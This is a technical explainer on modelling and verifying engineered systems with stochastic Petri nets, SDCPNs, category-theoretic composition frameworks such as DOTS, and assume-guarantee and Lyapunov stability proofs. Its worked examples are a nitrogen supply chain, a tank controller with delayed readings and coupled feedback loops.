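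Liveness has more than one definition. ARIA tests whether every transition can fire at least once. Petri net theorists usually require that every transition can still fire at some later time, whatever has happened so far. The net with the faulty ordering rule passes the weaker test, because draws, orders and deliveries can all happen at least once, but it fails the stricter one. ARIA also checks for deadlocks, which would catch this fault. The two checks could still miss a fault that permanently stops one customer's deliveries while the others continue.

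If tokens can pile up without limit, the search never finishes. But in a plain Petri net, extra tokens never prevent a sequence of firings (Esparza's monotonicity lemma). So if a sequence leads from one marking to the same marking plus extra tokens, the net can repeat it forever, adding more tokens each time. Finding one such sequence proves that the net is unbounded. All four questions are decidable for every plain Petri net, even one with infinitely many markings, although the computation can be enormous.

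### Adding time

Murata warned that more general models are harder to analyse. Researchers have accepted this difficulty because plain nets leave out so much, including time.

In a stochastic Petri net, each enabled transition draws a random delay, and the one with the shortest delay fires. The delay usually follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, so it exceeds t with probability e^(−λt). The chance that a transition fires first is then its rate divided by the sum of all enabled rates. In ARIA's model, the customer draws 0.80 units an hour, 0.16 units an hour boil off, and a tanker on a six-hour journey arrives at a rate of 1/6 per hour. The next event is therefore a draw with probability 71 per cent, an arrival with probability 15 per cent and boil-off with probability 14 per cent.

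An exponential delay has no memory, so a tanker that left five hours ago is no more likely to arrive in the next hour than one that has just left. The current marking is therefore enough to predict the future. This makes the net equivalent to a continuous-time Markov chain, a standard model that jumps between states at fixed rates, as *Performance Analysis of Distributed Training with Ring AllReduce* (2026) notes in its review of the method. If the number of markings is finite and not too large, a program can calculate probabilities from the chain without simulation.

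An engineer can now ask how often the tank runs dry. ARIA adds a second customer who shares the tanker. Suppose the first customer's tank falls to its reorder level of 16 units just as the tanker sets out for the other site. The tanker needs about 19 hours to reach the first customer: nine to get to the other site, four to return and six for the next delivery. The first customer uses 0.96 units an hour, so 16 units last about 17 hours and the tank runs dry about two hours before the tanker arrives.

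Adding rates can also lead an engineer to overlook a fault. With the figures above, a draw is five times as likely as a loss to boil-off, so under the faulty ordering rule the chance that the 42-unit tank empties before the eighth draw is about 5 in 10²¹. That figure holds only if the factory never closes, an assumption that isn't part of the plain net. If the factory draws seven units and then closes for a holiday, boil-off will empty the tank in about nine days.

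The exponential distribution also describes lorry journey times poorly. With a mean of six hours, it implies that about one journey in twelve takes less than half an hour and one in 55 takes more than a day.

### Adding data to tokens

In a coloured Petri net, tokens carry data, called their colour. ARIA's third gas model has two nitrogen tankers and one oxygen tanker. Each tanker token records which gas it carries, and a condition on the dispatch transition, called a guard, prevents a nitrogen tanker from going to an oxygen customer. This lets the engineer compare fleets of the same size but with different mixes of tankers. In ARIA's example, switching one tanker from nitrogen to oxygen can eliminate the oxygen shortages.

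If the data can take only finitely many values, colour makes a net shorter to write but not more powerful. Unfolding the net replaces the depot with one place for nitrogen tankers and another for oxygen tankers, and splits each transition in the same way. Master and Moeller (2025) proved in *Colored Petri Nets are Monoidal Double Functors* that unfolding preserves the processes of the original net, so all four checks still apply. But the unfolded net may be far too large to use. ARIA's model of a truck fleet has tokens with 19 data fields. If each field had only ten possible values, a single place would unfold into 10¹⁹ places.

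### Adding physics and noise

In ARIA's fourth gas model, one token represents the whole tank and carries its level and pressure as real numbers. While the token stays in its place, these numbers change according to a differential equation, dx = f(x) dt. Boil-off raises the pressure faster in a fuller tank because the gas has less space. When the pressure reaches the valve's limit, a transition fires and lets some gas out. An engineer can use this model to ask how full to keep the tank, since more liquid means fewer shortages but more gas lost through the valve.

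Differential equations also make it possible to model journey times realistically. When a tanker leaves, the model draws its journey time from a more suitable distribution and stores it on the token. This number falls by one each hour, and the tanker arrives when the number reaches zero.

The rate of a random event can depend on data that change in this way. In the truck model, brakes, engine and tyres wear at different speeds on different routes, and the breakdown rate depends on the most worn part. The fleet's operator can therefore ask when to service each truck, which would make little sense if a truck's chance of breaking down never changed.

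The last addition is continuous random noise, which turns the equation into a stochastic differential equation:

dx = f(x) dt + σ(x) dB

Here B is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random jitter, and σ sets its strength. ARIA uses Brownian motion in a model of a semiconductor factory, where silicon wafers pass through 28 steps on shared machines. The calibration of each machine chamber drifts at random, and drift in either direction causes more defects, but nobody counts the defects until the final inspection. With noise in the model, a manager can ask how many wafers a drifting chamber is likely to spoil before anyone notices.

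### What an SDCPN contains

A net with all these features is called an SDCPN. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed the formalism at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions. *Bisimulation Relations Between Automata, Stochastic Differential Equations and Petri Nets* (Everdij and Blom, 2010) lists twelve elements. Four describe the diagram: the places, the transitions, the arcs, and what each arc connects. Two set the type of data that tokens carry in each place, and one is a probability distribution for the initial marking. Two more give each place a drift f and a noise strength σ. The last three are the guards, the firing rates, and the rules that determine which tokens a firing produces and what data they carry.

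Some transitions fire immediately. Others fire when the data on their input tokens reach the edge of a region, as when the pressure reaches the valve's limit. The rest fire at random, at a rate D that may depend on the token data c, so the probability of firing within time t is

1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ D(c(s)) ds)

If D is constant, this is the exponential distribution again.

In Everdij and Blom's definition, each token's data follow an equation that involves only those data, and each token has its own independent noise. Both restrictions matter for world models, because they let two tokens affect each other only when a transition fires. A motor and a pump that exchange power continuously along a shaft would have to share a token, and someone would have to write its joint equation. Port-Hamiltonian models handle continuous exchange better.

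The definition also cannot express uncertainty about probabilities, because it requires an exact probability for every random event. When several transitions could fire at the same instant but would disable one another, it chooses among the possible combinations with equal probability. The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed returns a *set* of distributions, so that a proof can cover an unknown breakdown rate or an unpredictable person. Plain Petri nets partly allow for this, because they list what may happen without assigning probabilities. An engineer using an SDCPN would have to prove the result for a family of nets covering every rate in a given range to get the same protection.

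### The equivalence with stochastic hybrid systems

Mathematicians already had a model that combines continuous change, jumps and chance, the general stochastic hybrid system. It has a set of modes, and in each mode the continuous variables follow a stochastic differential equation. The system jumps either at random times, at a rate that may depend on its state, or when it reaches a boundary. A probability distribution determines where it lands. In *Hybrid Petri Nets with Diffusion*, Everdij and Blom proved that SDCPNs and these systems can represent each other.

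Their later paper shows the translation with a small example. An aircraft has an engine system and a navigation system, and each fails and recovers at random. The aircraft flies normally while both work and follows a different equation if either fails, and wind adds noise. Everdij and Blom first draw separate nets for the aircraft, the engine and the navigation, then connect them with arcs into one net with seven places. To translate the net, they build the reachability graph of its token counts and drop the markings that enable an immediate transition, since the net spends no time in them. Eight modes remain, four in flight and four after landing. If the engine fails at rate δ₄ and the navigation at rate δ₆, failures end normal flight at rate δ₄ + δ₆, and the engine is the cause with probability δ₄/(δ₄ + δ₆).

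Everdij and Blom give conditions for each direction of the translation. A hybrid system can be translated into an SDCPN if it has finitely many modes and the equation in each mode has a solution with a unique probability distribution. The reverse translation works if no immediate transition is enabled at the start and the number of tokens stays finite. The two models are then probabilistically equivalent, so any event has the same probability in both. An engineer can therefore build a model part by part as a Petri net and analyse it with methods developed for hybrid systems.

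Many of those methods also rely on the strong Markov property, which means that the future depends only on the present state, even if "the present" is a random moment such as when a valve opens. The standard proof of this property for hybrid systems requires f and σ to be bounded, among other conditions. That rules out even a simple linear equation if its variable is unbounded. Everdij and Blom provide a second translation, into hybrid stochastic differential equations, which allows f and σ to grow with the state but requires firing rates to be bounded.

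The translation also brings back the state explosion. Each extra aircraft system that can fail adds two places and three transitions to the net (one for failure, one for repair and one that takes the aircraft out of normal flight), but it doubles the number of modes in the hybrid system. With ten such systems, the net has 20 places for them, while the hybrid system has 1,024 combinations of working and failed. The Petri net is much easier to write and read, but it doesn't reduce the number of modes that a method has to go through if it takes them one by one.

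### Proofs about tokens that carry real numbers

The four checks assume that a program can list the markings, or that extra tokens never stop a transition from firing. Once a token carries a real number, such as the level of the tank, there are infinitely many states between any two levels, so no list can be complete. SDCPNs also have inhibitor arcs, which block a transition while a place holds a token, so the monotonicity lemma fails too.

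Deleting all the data, rates and guards from an SDCPN leaves a plain net. Guards and timing can only prevent firings, so every sequence of events in the SDCPN is also possible in the plain net, provided each firing always produces the same number of tokens. Any invariant of the plain net therefore holds in the SDCPN too, and an engineer can still prove that no tanker is ever in two places at once. But the amount of liquid is now a number on a token, so its conservation has to be proved from the differential equations instead of by counting tokens.

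Noise also makes yes-or-no questions less useful. Brownian motion can, with a tiny probability, move a variable a long way in a short time, so every dangerous state is reachable in many noisy models. It is more useful to ask whether the probability of reaching such a state is below the acceptable limit ε.

ARIA calls the extension of formal guarantees to such models "an open research problem". A team led by Jade Master, co-author of the unfolding proof, has £279,000 from ARIA to work on it. In an update from about October 2026 on Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, Master reported a first method for checking SDCPNs by Monte Carlo, which runs a model many times with random outcomes. Petrinaut, the programme's modelling software, already uses the method. The next steps still included a logic for stating safety specifications over time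 and theorems for checking large nets part by part. Master expects work on checking SDCPNs to remain unfinished when the programme ends in November 2027.

Monte Carlo checking gives statistical evidence rather than a proof. If none of n independent runs fails, we can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of failure is below about 3/n. Showing that the probability is below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion runs, although methods for simulating rare events can reduce this number.

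## What does category theory add?

The nitrogen supply needs more than one kind of model. An energy-based model suits the pressure in the tank, a Petri net suits the orders and deliveries, and the ordering rule is a program that reads a gauge and returns a decision. Each formalism has its own rule for joining parts. Physical ports join when their efforts are equal and their flows opposite. Petri nets can join at shared places, and programs join when the output of one becomes the input of the next. None of these rules covers the case where the pressure in the tank triggers an order.

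*Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (Bakirtzis, 2021), a dissertation on machines controlled by software, calls the problem of building larger models from smaller ones within a single formalism "largely solved". Relating models across formalisms is harder. According to *Compositional Thinking in Cyberphysical Systems Theory* (Bakirtzis, Subrahmanian and Fleming, 2021), engineers try to do this by agreeing on names. Two teams may then use the same name for the level of a tank without anyone having shown that their models treat the level the same way.

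Category theory defines "joining" broadly enough to cover all three rules, and provides a precise test of whether a translation between formalisms preserves joining.

### Categories and functors

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If an arrow f goes from X to Y and an arrow g goes from Y to Z, the category must contain a composite arrow g∘f from X to Z. Each object has an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow. When three arrows follow one another, the result must be the same whichever adjacent pair we compose first. For example, sets and functions form a category. To describe open systems, we can take interfaces as the objects and systems as the arrows. Composing two arrows then means connecting two systems, and when we connect three in a row, it doesn't matter which connection we make first.

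A functor F is a structure-preserving translation from one category to another. Its main requirement is

F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f)

The left side joins two systems and then translates the result, while the right side translates each system and then joins the translations. If F translates diagrams into equations, a team can derive the equations of its own part and join them to another team's equations to get the equations of the whole.

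### Gluing Petri nets together

*Open Petri Nets* (Baez and Master, 2018) defines an open Petri net from X to Y as an ordinary Petri net with two functions, one from the set X to the net's places and one from the set Y to the net's places. These functions pick out the places where tokens can enter or leave. Joining a net from X to Y with a net from Y to Z means putting the two side by side, then merging a place in the first with a place in the second whenever both correspond to the same element of Y. Mathematicians call this operation a pushout.

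We can build the earlier nitrogen net this way. The customer's net has four places (liquid, empty space, order permits and orders waiting) and three transitions (draw, boil off and order). The supplier's net has its own copies of those four places, two more for the tanker, and the transitions dispatch and deliver. Before merging, the two nets have ten places in total. Merging the four pairs of matching places leaves six places and five transitions, which is the net in the earlier table.

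Baez and Master used a general theorem about "structured cospans" to prove that this gluing obeys the rules. For Petri nets, they only had to show that nets can always be merged in the required way, and that a set of ports can be turned into a net with places and no transitions. *Structured Cospans* (Baez and Courser, 2019) also applies the theorem to electrical circuits and chemical reaction networks.

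A net is a diagram that can have more than one kind of behaviour, and Baez and Master study two. The first is the collection of all processes the net can carry out, where a process is any combination of firings in sequence or in parallel. The translation from nets to processes satisfies the functor rule, so the processes of the whole net follow from those of its parts.

The second kind of behaviour records only which markings of the output places can be reached from which markings of the input places, with no tokens left elsewhere. The map from nets to these reachability relations is only a *lax* functor, which means that composing the parts' relations gives pairs of markings that are connected in the whole net but may miss others.

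Suppose a manufacturer makes a vaccine batch, a distributor tests it, the manufacturer packs it and the distributor delivers it. Their nets share places for untested, tested and packed batches. In the joined net, raw material can become a delivered batch. But the manufacturer's relation only shows raw material becoming an untested batch, and the distributor's net alone cannot turn an untested batch into a delivered one. Joining the two relations allows only one handover, so the result omits the delivery. This error is dangerous because an engineer could wrongly conclude that an unwanted state is unreachable. The translation into processes avoids it by keeping the individual firings, so the two companies' steps can alternate after the nets are joined.

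### Diagrams of physical systems

*A Compositional Framework for Bond Graphs* (Coya, 2017) applies the same separation to bond graphs. The diagrams are built from eight basic pieces, four for each of the two kinds of junction: one joins two bonds into one, one splits a bond into two, one begins a bond, and one ends a bond. A functor then assigns each diagram the set of efforts and flows it allows.

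Take two 1-junctions, each joining two bonds into one, and feed the output of the first into the second:

E₁ + E₂ = E′ and F₁ = F₂ = F′

E′ + E₃ = E₄ and F′ = F₃ = F₄

Eliminating E′ and F′ leaves E₁ + E₂ + E₃ = E₄, with all four outer flows equal. These are the equations of a single 1-junction with four bonds, which an engineer would get by merging the two junctions in the diagram first.

The allowed sets are Lagrangian relations, which are closely related to Dirac structures and, like them, have half as many dimensions as variables. *A Compositional Framework for Passive Linear Networks* (2015) proves that joining two Lagrangian relations always gives another. This result parallels the composition theorem for Dirac structures.

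Coya gives a second functor, which treats each bond as a pair of wires and assigns the diagram a set of electrical potentials and currents. The voltage is the difference between the two potentials, and the currents in the two wires are equal and opposite. These relations convert efforts and flows into potentials and currents. Coya proves that converting at the inputs and then using the wire equations gives the same result as using the effort and flow equations and then converting at the outputs, which makes the conversion a natural transformation between the two functors.

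Finding the right category was harder than the familiar diagrams suggest. One candidate correctly described only how the two kinds of junction interact, and another correctly described only each junction separately. Coya kept only the rules that hold in both candidates. A category must also contain every composite of matching pieces, including diagrams that engineers avoid because they have no useful physical meaning. The account covers only junctions, leaving out capacitors, flywheels and resistors, so it doesn't include stored energy or change over time.

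### Wiring diagrams and operads

An arrow in a category has one start and one end, which makes it awkward for describing a motor made of six parts. An operad is similar to a category, but its operations can have several inputs. For open systems, these operations are wiring diagrams. A wiring diagram has an inner box for each part and an outer box for the whole, and its wires show how the interfaces connect. We can put one wiring diagram inside a box of another, as when an engineer opens a box marked "motor" to see the coil and rotor.

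At this stage the boxes are empty. An algebra of the operad specifies what can go in them. It assigns a set of systems S(I) to each interface I and a function to each wiring diagram w:

S(w): S(I₁) × … × S(Iₙ) → S(J)

The function takes one system for each inner box and returns the joined system, with interface J. If we nest one diagram inside another and fill all the boxes at once, we must get the same system as when we assemble the inner diagram first.

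Lynch proves that port-Hamiltonian systems form an algebra of an operad. The connections are power-conserving relations between ports, and by the composition theorem, nesting them gives another relation of the same kind. In the earlier motor example, one team could join the source, coil and resistance into an electrical unit, while another joined the rotor and friction. Connecting the two units through the gyrator would give the same equations as connecting all six parts at once. Unlike Coya's junctions, Lynch's parts store energy, so their state can change.

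The same wiring diagram can have several algebras. Bakirtzis and colleagues draw a drone with boxes for its sensor, controller and flight dynamics. They first fill the boxes with linear differential equations, then with contracts, which list the pairs of inputs and outputs that each part may have. A natural transformation from behaviour to contracts lets an engineer who changes a part see how its contract must change. The engineer gets the same contract for the whole drone by converting each part's behaviour and combining the contracts as by combining the parts first and converting the behaviour of the whole.

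Bakirtzis and colleagues also explain that all the boxes in a diagram must contain the same type of system, unless someone has worked out what happens when two types are joined. Drawing a program and a motor in one diagram does not provide the rule for joining them. In their drone example, they meet this restriction by reducing the sensor and controller to trivial functions, so that the whole drone is a linear system. That works for their example, but it would leave out the digital controller's delays, which made the imitation spring unstable.

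### DOTS

The double operadic theory of systems (DOTS) is a general framework for joining and comparing systems. Libkind and Myers developed it in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025), with funding from ARIA. Modellers choose their own definition of "system" by answering six questions, and the answers make up a "systems theory". The table gives the answers for open Petri nets and for Moore machines, which are simple models of a program or digital circuit.

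| Question | Open Petri nets | Moore machines |
|---|---|---|
| What is a system? | A Petri net with some places exposed | A set of states, an update rule and a readout |
| What is an interface? | A set of ports | A set of inputs and a set of outputs |
| How can interfaces interact? | Ports merge | Outputs feed inputs |
| What does joining produce? | A larger net | A machine whose state lists the states of its parts |
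| What is a map between systems? | A translation of places and transitions | A translation of states that matches updates and readouts |
| When can we join maps? | When they agree on the merged ports | When they agree along the wires |

Libkind and Myers illustrate the first four answers with an epidemic. One Petri net has a single transition, infection, which turns a susceptible person and an infected person into two infected people. Another has a single transition, recovery, which turns an infected person into a recovered one. Each net exposes both its places. A wiring diagram merges the two places for infected people, producing the SIR (susceptible, infected, recovered) model.

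The last two questions concern maps, which are the main addition to the operads described above. One map goes from the SIR model to a model with only two groups, in which people who recover become susceptible again. This map sends both "susceptible" and "recovered" to "susceptible", which drops the distinction between them and is called coarse-graining. Another map places the SIR model inside a larger one in which infected people can also die.

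We can use such maps to work out which conclusions transfer from one model to another. Every firing in the first net corresponds to a firing in the second, so the second is a sound abstraction of the first, and a proof that something cannot happen in the second also holds for the first. In the two-group model, no one can become infected if no one is infected at the start, so the same is true of the SIR model. The SIR model contains no deaths, but this does not prove that the larger model containing it has none. However, the two-group model allows a person to be infected twice, which the SIR model does not.

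A map can also represent a single run of a system. Libkind and Myers use a clock, a machine whose states are the integers and which adds one at each step. A map from this clock to another machine assigns a state to each moment, following the machine's update rule. For differential equations, the clock is dt/dt = 1, and the maps from it are the solutions. In one of their examples, a machine counts from 0 to 3 and starts again, but shows only whether the count is odd or even. With a constant input of 1, the same output sequence corresponds to two different runs, since 0 and 2 both show as even.

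Maps in the other direction can serve as certificates. Corfield (2025) explains in *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory* that a Lyapunov function can be understood as a map from a complicated system to a simple stable one, such as dy/dt = 0. An exact map to that system is a quantity that never changes, like the energy of a circuit with no losses. A Lyapunov function may also decrease, so the theory has to allow maps that satisfy an inequality instead of an equation.

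The word "double" in DOTS refers to these two directions, joining and comparing. They work together, which answers the sixth question. Suppose one map simplifies a detailed model of a tank and another does the same for a model of its supplier. If the maps agree where the tank and supplier connect, they combine into a map from the joined detailed model to the joined simple one. An engineer can therefore simplify a large model part by part and still have a sound abstraction of the whole. Earlier frameworks could also join systems, but many could compare only systems with identical interfaces.

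### A counter that miscounts

Following the rules for joining systems does not guarantee that the result works as intended. Libkind and Myers connect two small counters, each of which holds 0 or 1. A counter flips when its input is 1 and otherwise stays the same. The first counter receives the outside input, and its output becomes the input of the second. If the outside input stays at 1, the pair repeatedly counts from 0 to 3 in binary, with the first counter holding the ones digit and the second holding the twos digit.

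Libkind and Myers call the result a mod 4 counter, but it counts correctly only while the input is 1. Suppose the input changes to 0 when the count is 1. The first counter stays at 1 and keeps sending 1 to the second, which flips at every step. The count then alternates between 3 and 1, although it should stay at 1. Both counters work correctly, and the mistake is in the wiring. Someone trying to prove that reading the two digits as a number gives a map to a true mod 4 counter would find the mistake, because the update rules disagree when the count is 1 and the input is 0.

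### Three ways to join systems

Libkind and Myers group many systems theories by how their parts join, and give a general construction for each group.

| Style | What a connection does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing parts | Merges pieces of two diagrams | Petri nets, circuit diagrams |
| Sharing variables | Requires two systems to agree on a value | Hamiltonian mechanics, Lagrangian relations |
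| Feeding outputs to inputs | Sets one system's input from another's output | Moore machines, differential equations with inputs |

These styles affect safety differently. Connecting two systems by sharing variables can only rule behaviours out. If a motor never exceeds a certain speed whatever happens at its ports, connecting a pump to it cannot change that. Gluing two nets together can add behaviours, because a place that never receives a token in one net may receive many from a transition in the other. A property that holds for the first net alone may therefore fail in the combined net.

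Feeding outputs to inputs requires the modeler to decide which variable is the cause. That is natural for a program, which reads a gauge without affecting it, but for physical parts the modeler must make a choice that a bond graph leaves open. However, the third style has the widest range. It covers both machines with several possible next states and partially observable Markov decision processes, which are standard models of an agent that acts under uncertainty and sees only part of the state.

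The nitrogen supply would use all three styles. An engineer would have to translate the parts into a common theory to join them into one model, and the translations should respect composition.

### Translating without losing the connections

Euler's method is one translation of this kind. It turns a differential equation dx/dt = u(x, i), where i is an input, into a machine that moves in steps of length h:

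x_new = x + h·u(x, i)

If we convert two systems separately and then connect them, we get the same machine as if we had connected them first. This lets us put a physical process and a program in the same diagram. Libkind and Myers expect that the more accurate Runge–Kutta methods can be treated the same way.

But a translation can preserve every connection and still lose a safety property. Consider a mass on a spring that oscillates at ω radians per second without friction. Its true energy is constant, but Euler's method with a step of h seconds multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω² at each step. With ω = 10 and h = 0.01, the computed energy grows by 1 per cent per step, or about 2.7-fold every second. Euler's method has turned a passive system into one that is not passive. Anyone who proves a limit on the translated model still has to bound how far it differs from the original.

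Another translation removes probabilities by replacing each distribution over next states with the set of states it allows. This also respects composition under suitable mathematical conditions, so an engineer can remove the probabilities from each part before composing them, or from the whole afterward, and get the same model. The resulting model can show that an event is impossible, but not that it is rare.

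### Is this only a new name for old engineering?

Much of what these theories describe was already known. Engineers joined circuits with Kirchhoff's laws long before anyone modelled circuits as arrows in a category, and van der Schaft and others worked out how to compose port-Hamiltonian systems without using operads. Lynch describes the thesis as mainly a work of integration. Bakirtzis and colleagues concede that control theory and contract-based design have their own accounts of composition, and say that category theory will organise the mathematics of a field rather than change it.

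For someone who works entirely within one mature formalism, the objection is largely right. Restating the motor as an element of an operad algebra does not tighten its speed limit, and it may make the model harder to review. A grid engineer can read a circuit diagram, but probably not a "symmetric monoidal loose right module", the formal name for a systems theory in DOTS. Software could hide this language from its users, but Bakirtzis and colleagues say the claim of better scalability still depends on building such tools and testing them with practitioners.

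The case for category theory is stronger when several formalisms have to work together. To use its definitions, a modeller must state which systems can connect and what the result will be, and this requirement exposed the difficulty with the drone's sensor and controller. Category theory also gives programmers a common structure to implement. A program that handles nested wiring diagrams can use the same code for Petri nets and differential equations, with a separate module for what goes in the boxes. This helps with organisation and error-checking, which matter in a model that many teams share.

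### What still needs a separate proof

Libkind and Myers's general constructions save repeated work. For gluing, a modeller supplies a category in which pushouts exist and chooses which objects serve as ports. For sharing variables, the category needs pullbacks, the opposite operation. For feeding outputs to inputs, the modeller specifies what a state is and how it can change. The construction then provides the interfaces, the rule for joining systems, the maps between them, and a proof that these fit together.

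Category theory does not provide the particular maps an engineer needs, such as a Lyapunov function or a useful abstraction of the tank. Someone still has to find them and check that they are valid. The framework also does not prevent state explosion by itself, so someone has to find a simpler model to which the joined system maps.

Some of the theory is also unfinished. Libkind and Myers left assume-guarantee reasoning to later work. This method proves each part safe under a stated assumption about its surroundings. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) addresses this for one kind of certificate, and *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) deals with behaviour over time in systems that involve chance or have several possible next steps. The foundations are changing too. *Twisted double functors and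 loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026) recasts how DOTS attaches systems to their interfaces.

Finally, each property needs its own proof that it survives composition, and some properties do not survive. In Coya's example, a single pendulum swings predictably, but hanging one from another produces a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. Its equations still follow from its parts and their connection, even though the parts' predictability is lost. Corfield suggests that lax functors can help, since the gap between the two sides of the functor rule indicates how far a property fails to compose. For the vaccine batch, that gap consists of the deliveries that need more than one handover.

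## When does a proof about the parts hold for the whole?

A proof about one part of a plant usually depends on the other parts. A tank stays within its limits only if the pump stops in time, and the pump stops in time only if the tank's gauge is right. In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer states an assumption about each part's surroundings, proves that the part behaves well if the assumption holds, then proves that the other parts satisfy it. Amir Pnueli, a computer scientist, formulated the method in 1985, and it became a central tool for checking software. In April 2026, *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, restated the method within DOTS.

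### The assume-guarantee rule

Take a Moore machine with an update rule u, which turns a state s and an input i into the next state u(s, i), and a readout v(s), which other parts can see. The engineer chooses a condition φ that describes the safe states, an assumption α about the inputs and a guarantee γ about the outputs. Capucci and Myers call the machine certified if

φ(s) and α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i))

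φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

The upper line is the step condition, which requires that a safe state and an acceptable input lead to another safe state. The lower line is the readout condition, which requires that the machine, in a safe state, show only outputs that meet its guarantee. Neither condition involves any other machine, so the team that built this one can prove both without seeing the rest of the plant.

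The connections need a check of their own. In a wiring diagram, each inner box has an assumption and a guarantee, and so does the outer box. The diagram passes if

inner guarantees and outer assumption ⇒ every inner assumption

inner guarantees ⇒ outer guarantee

The outer assumption covers whatever comes from outside the diagram, such as customer demand. If every part and the diagram pass their checks, the joined machine is certified too. Once all its parts are in safe states, they stay there as long as the outside inputs meet the outer assumption. The joined machine has its own assumption and guarantee, so another team can put it into a larger diagram without redoing its proof.

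The tank's safety and the controller's behavior depend on each other, but the argument isn't circular because it derives safety at each step from the step before. A Moore machine's output depends only on its current state, so if every part is safe now, every output meets its guarantee now. The wiring check then shows that every input is acceptable now, and the step condition makes every part safe at the next step. By induction, if all the parts start safe, they stay safe forever. If outputs depended instantly on inputs, two parts' guarantees could depend on each other at the same step, leaving no way to prove either one first.

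The induction can prove that something never happens, but not that something eventually does. The nitrogen supplier, for example, orders a load for every eight units drawn. The factory can keep drawing as long as tankers keep coming, and the tankers keep coming as long as the factory keeps drawing. Both statements are true, but they don't rule out the system stopping for good with an empty tank and no tanker on its way, because neither condition would then be met. Proving that a delivery eventually comes requires a different argument, such as one based on a quantity that falls at every step until the tanker arrives.

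Capucci and Myers also prove a rule for the maps of the previous section, which carry safety proofs from a simple model to a detailed one. If a map σ takes a detailed machine to a simpler one that is certified with safety condition φ, then the detailed machine is certified with the safety condition φ(σ(s)).

### A tank and its controller

Suppose a tank holds a whole number of units and is safe at levels 2 to 8. At each step, customers take 0 or 1 unit, and a controller adds 1 unit if the gauge reads 5 or less and nothing otherwise.

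The tank's state is its level, which is also its readout. The guarantee is that the gauge reads between 2 and 8. The assumption is that customers take at most one unit and the controller adds at most one, adding exactly one when the level is 2 and none when it is 8. This assumption can refer to the level because Capucci and Myers let an assumption depend on the machine's current output. The step condition holds because the level changes by at most one, so from any level between 3 and 7 it stays between 2 and 8. At level 2 the added unit covers whatever customers take, and at level 8 nothing comes in.

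The controller has no memory, so we can treat it as part of the wiring. At level 2 the reading is below 6, so the controller adds a unit, and at level 8 it adds nothing. If customers take at most one unit per step, all the tank's assumptions hold, so the level never leaves the safe range.

The tank's part of this proof does not use the threshold of 5. Any threshold from 2 to 7 passes the wiring check, so an engineer can change the threshold within that range without changing the proof about the tank.

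Now suppose the readings are k steps old, and the level has just risen to 5 when customers stop taking anything. With current readings, the controller would add one more unit, read 6 and stop. The delay makes it add k further units before it reads 6, so the level reaches 6 + k. The level cannot go higher, because the controller adds a unit only if the level was at most 5 k steps earlier, and the level can rise by at most k in that time. A similar argument shows that heavy demand can bring the level down to 5 − k.

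| Age of reading (steps) | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |

These figures are for a tank that starts at 5 or 6 with matching readings. At k = 3 the tank overfills, and the proof fails where it should. When the level is 8, the reading may still be 5, so the controller adds a unit that the tank's assumption forbids.

However, a careless choice of parts makes the proof fail much sooner. Let k = 1, and suppose the engineer models the gauge as a separate machine that stores the last reading. The rule then combines one condition on the level with another on the stored reading. It cannot express that the level and the stored reading differ by at most one, so the proof must allow for a full tank with a stored reading of 2. In that case the controller would add a ninth unit. No pair of separate conditions avoids this problem, even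 though the real level never exceeds 7.

Treating the tank and its gauge as one part fixes this. The safety condition can then require all stored levels to lie between 2 and 8 and successive levels to differ by at most one. With this condition, the step proof works for k = 1 and k = 2 and fails at k = 3, as it should. Assume-guarantee reasoning can therefore reject a safe system because of where it was divided, but it does not accept an unsafe system whose assumptions hold.

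### Lyapunov functions with inputs

For differential equations, Capucci and Myers replace the safe range, which is a yes-or-no condition, with a quantity that shrinks. An ordinary Lyapunov function can only decrease, which is too strict for an open system because a strong enough input can push the state away from its equilibrium. They therefore use input-to-state stability, which the control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. A system has this property if its state eventually comes close to the equilibrium, within a distance that depends on the size of the inputs.

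To prove it for a system dx/dt = f(x, a) with input a, an engineer looks for a function φ that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and satisfies

dφ/dt ≤ α(a) − κ(φ)

Here α measures the size of the input, and κ is a function that starts at zero and increases without limit. Whenever κ(φ) is larger than α(a), φ has to fall. Take dx/dt = −x + a and φ = x². Then dφ/dt = −2x² + 2ax, and since 2ax is never more than a² + x²,

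dφ/dt ≤ a² − x²

So if the input stays between −3 and 3, we know without solving the equation that x eventually comes as close as we like to that range.

When systems are connected, inequalities replace implications. One system's function φ bounds the size of its output, and α bounds how much that output can disturb the next system. Each connection uses up some of the decay that keeps φ down, an amount Capucci and Myers call the slack. The slacks add up with each connection, and the proof works only if some decay remains after all of them.

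Let x drive a second system, dy/dt = −y + 3x. The same calculation gives d(y²)/dt ≤ 9x² − y². If we simply add the two functions, we get

d(x² + y²)/dt ≤ a² + 8x² − y²

which proves nothing, because the term 8x² can make the right side as large as we like. The connection needs nine times as much decay as the system for x supplies. But we may give x² a greater weight. With weight 18,

d(18x² + y²)/dt ≤ 18a² − 9x² − y² ≤ 18a² − ½(18x² + y²)

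Now the connection uses half of the decay in the term 18x², and the rest is enough. For linear systems in a chain, where each system affects only those after it, suitable weights always exist. Sontag showed that nonlinear systems with this stability property also keep it when connected in series.

### Feedback loops

Loops are harder, because a weight that helps in one direction hurts in the other. Let the two systems drive each other:

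dx/dt = −x + hy

dy/dt = −y + gx

where g and h are positive. If x² has weight w and y² has weight 1, the effect of x on y requires w > g², and the effect of y on x requires w < 1/h². Both are possible only if gh < 1. With g = 3 and h = 0.3, any weight between 9 and 11.1 works. With h = 0.4 no weight works, and the system really is unstable: a disturbance can double about every seven seconds, if time is in seconds.

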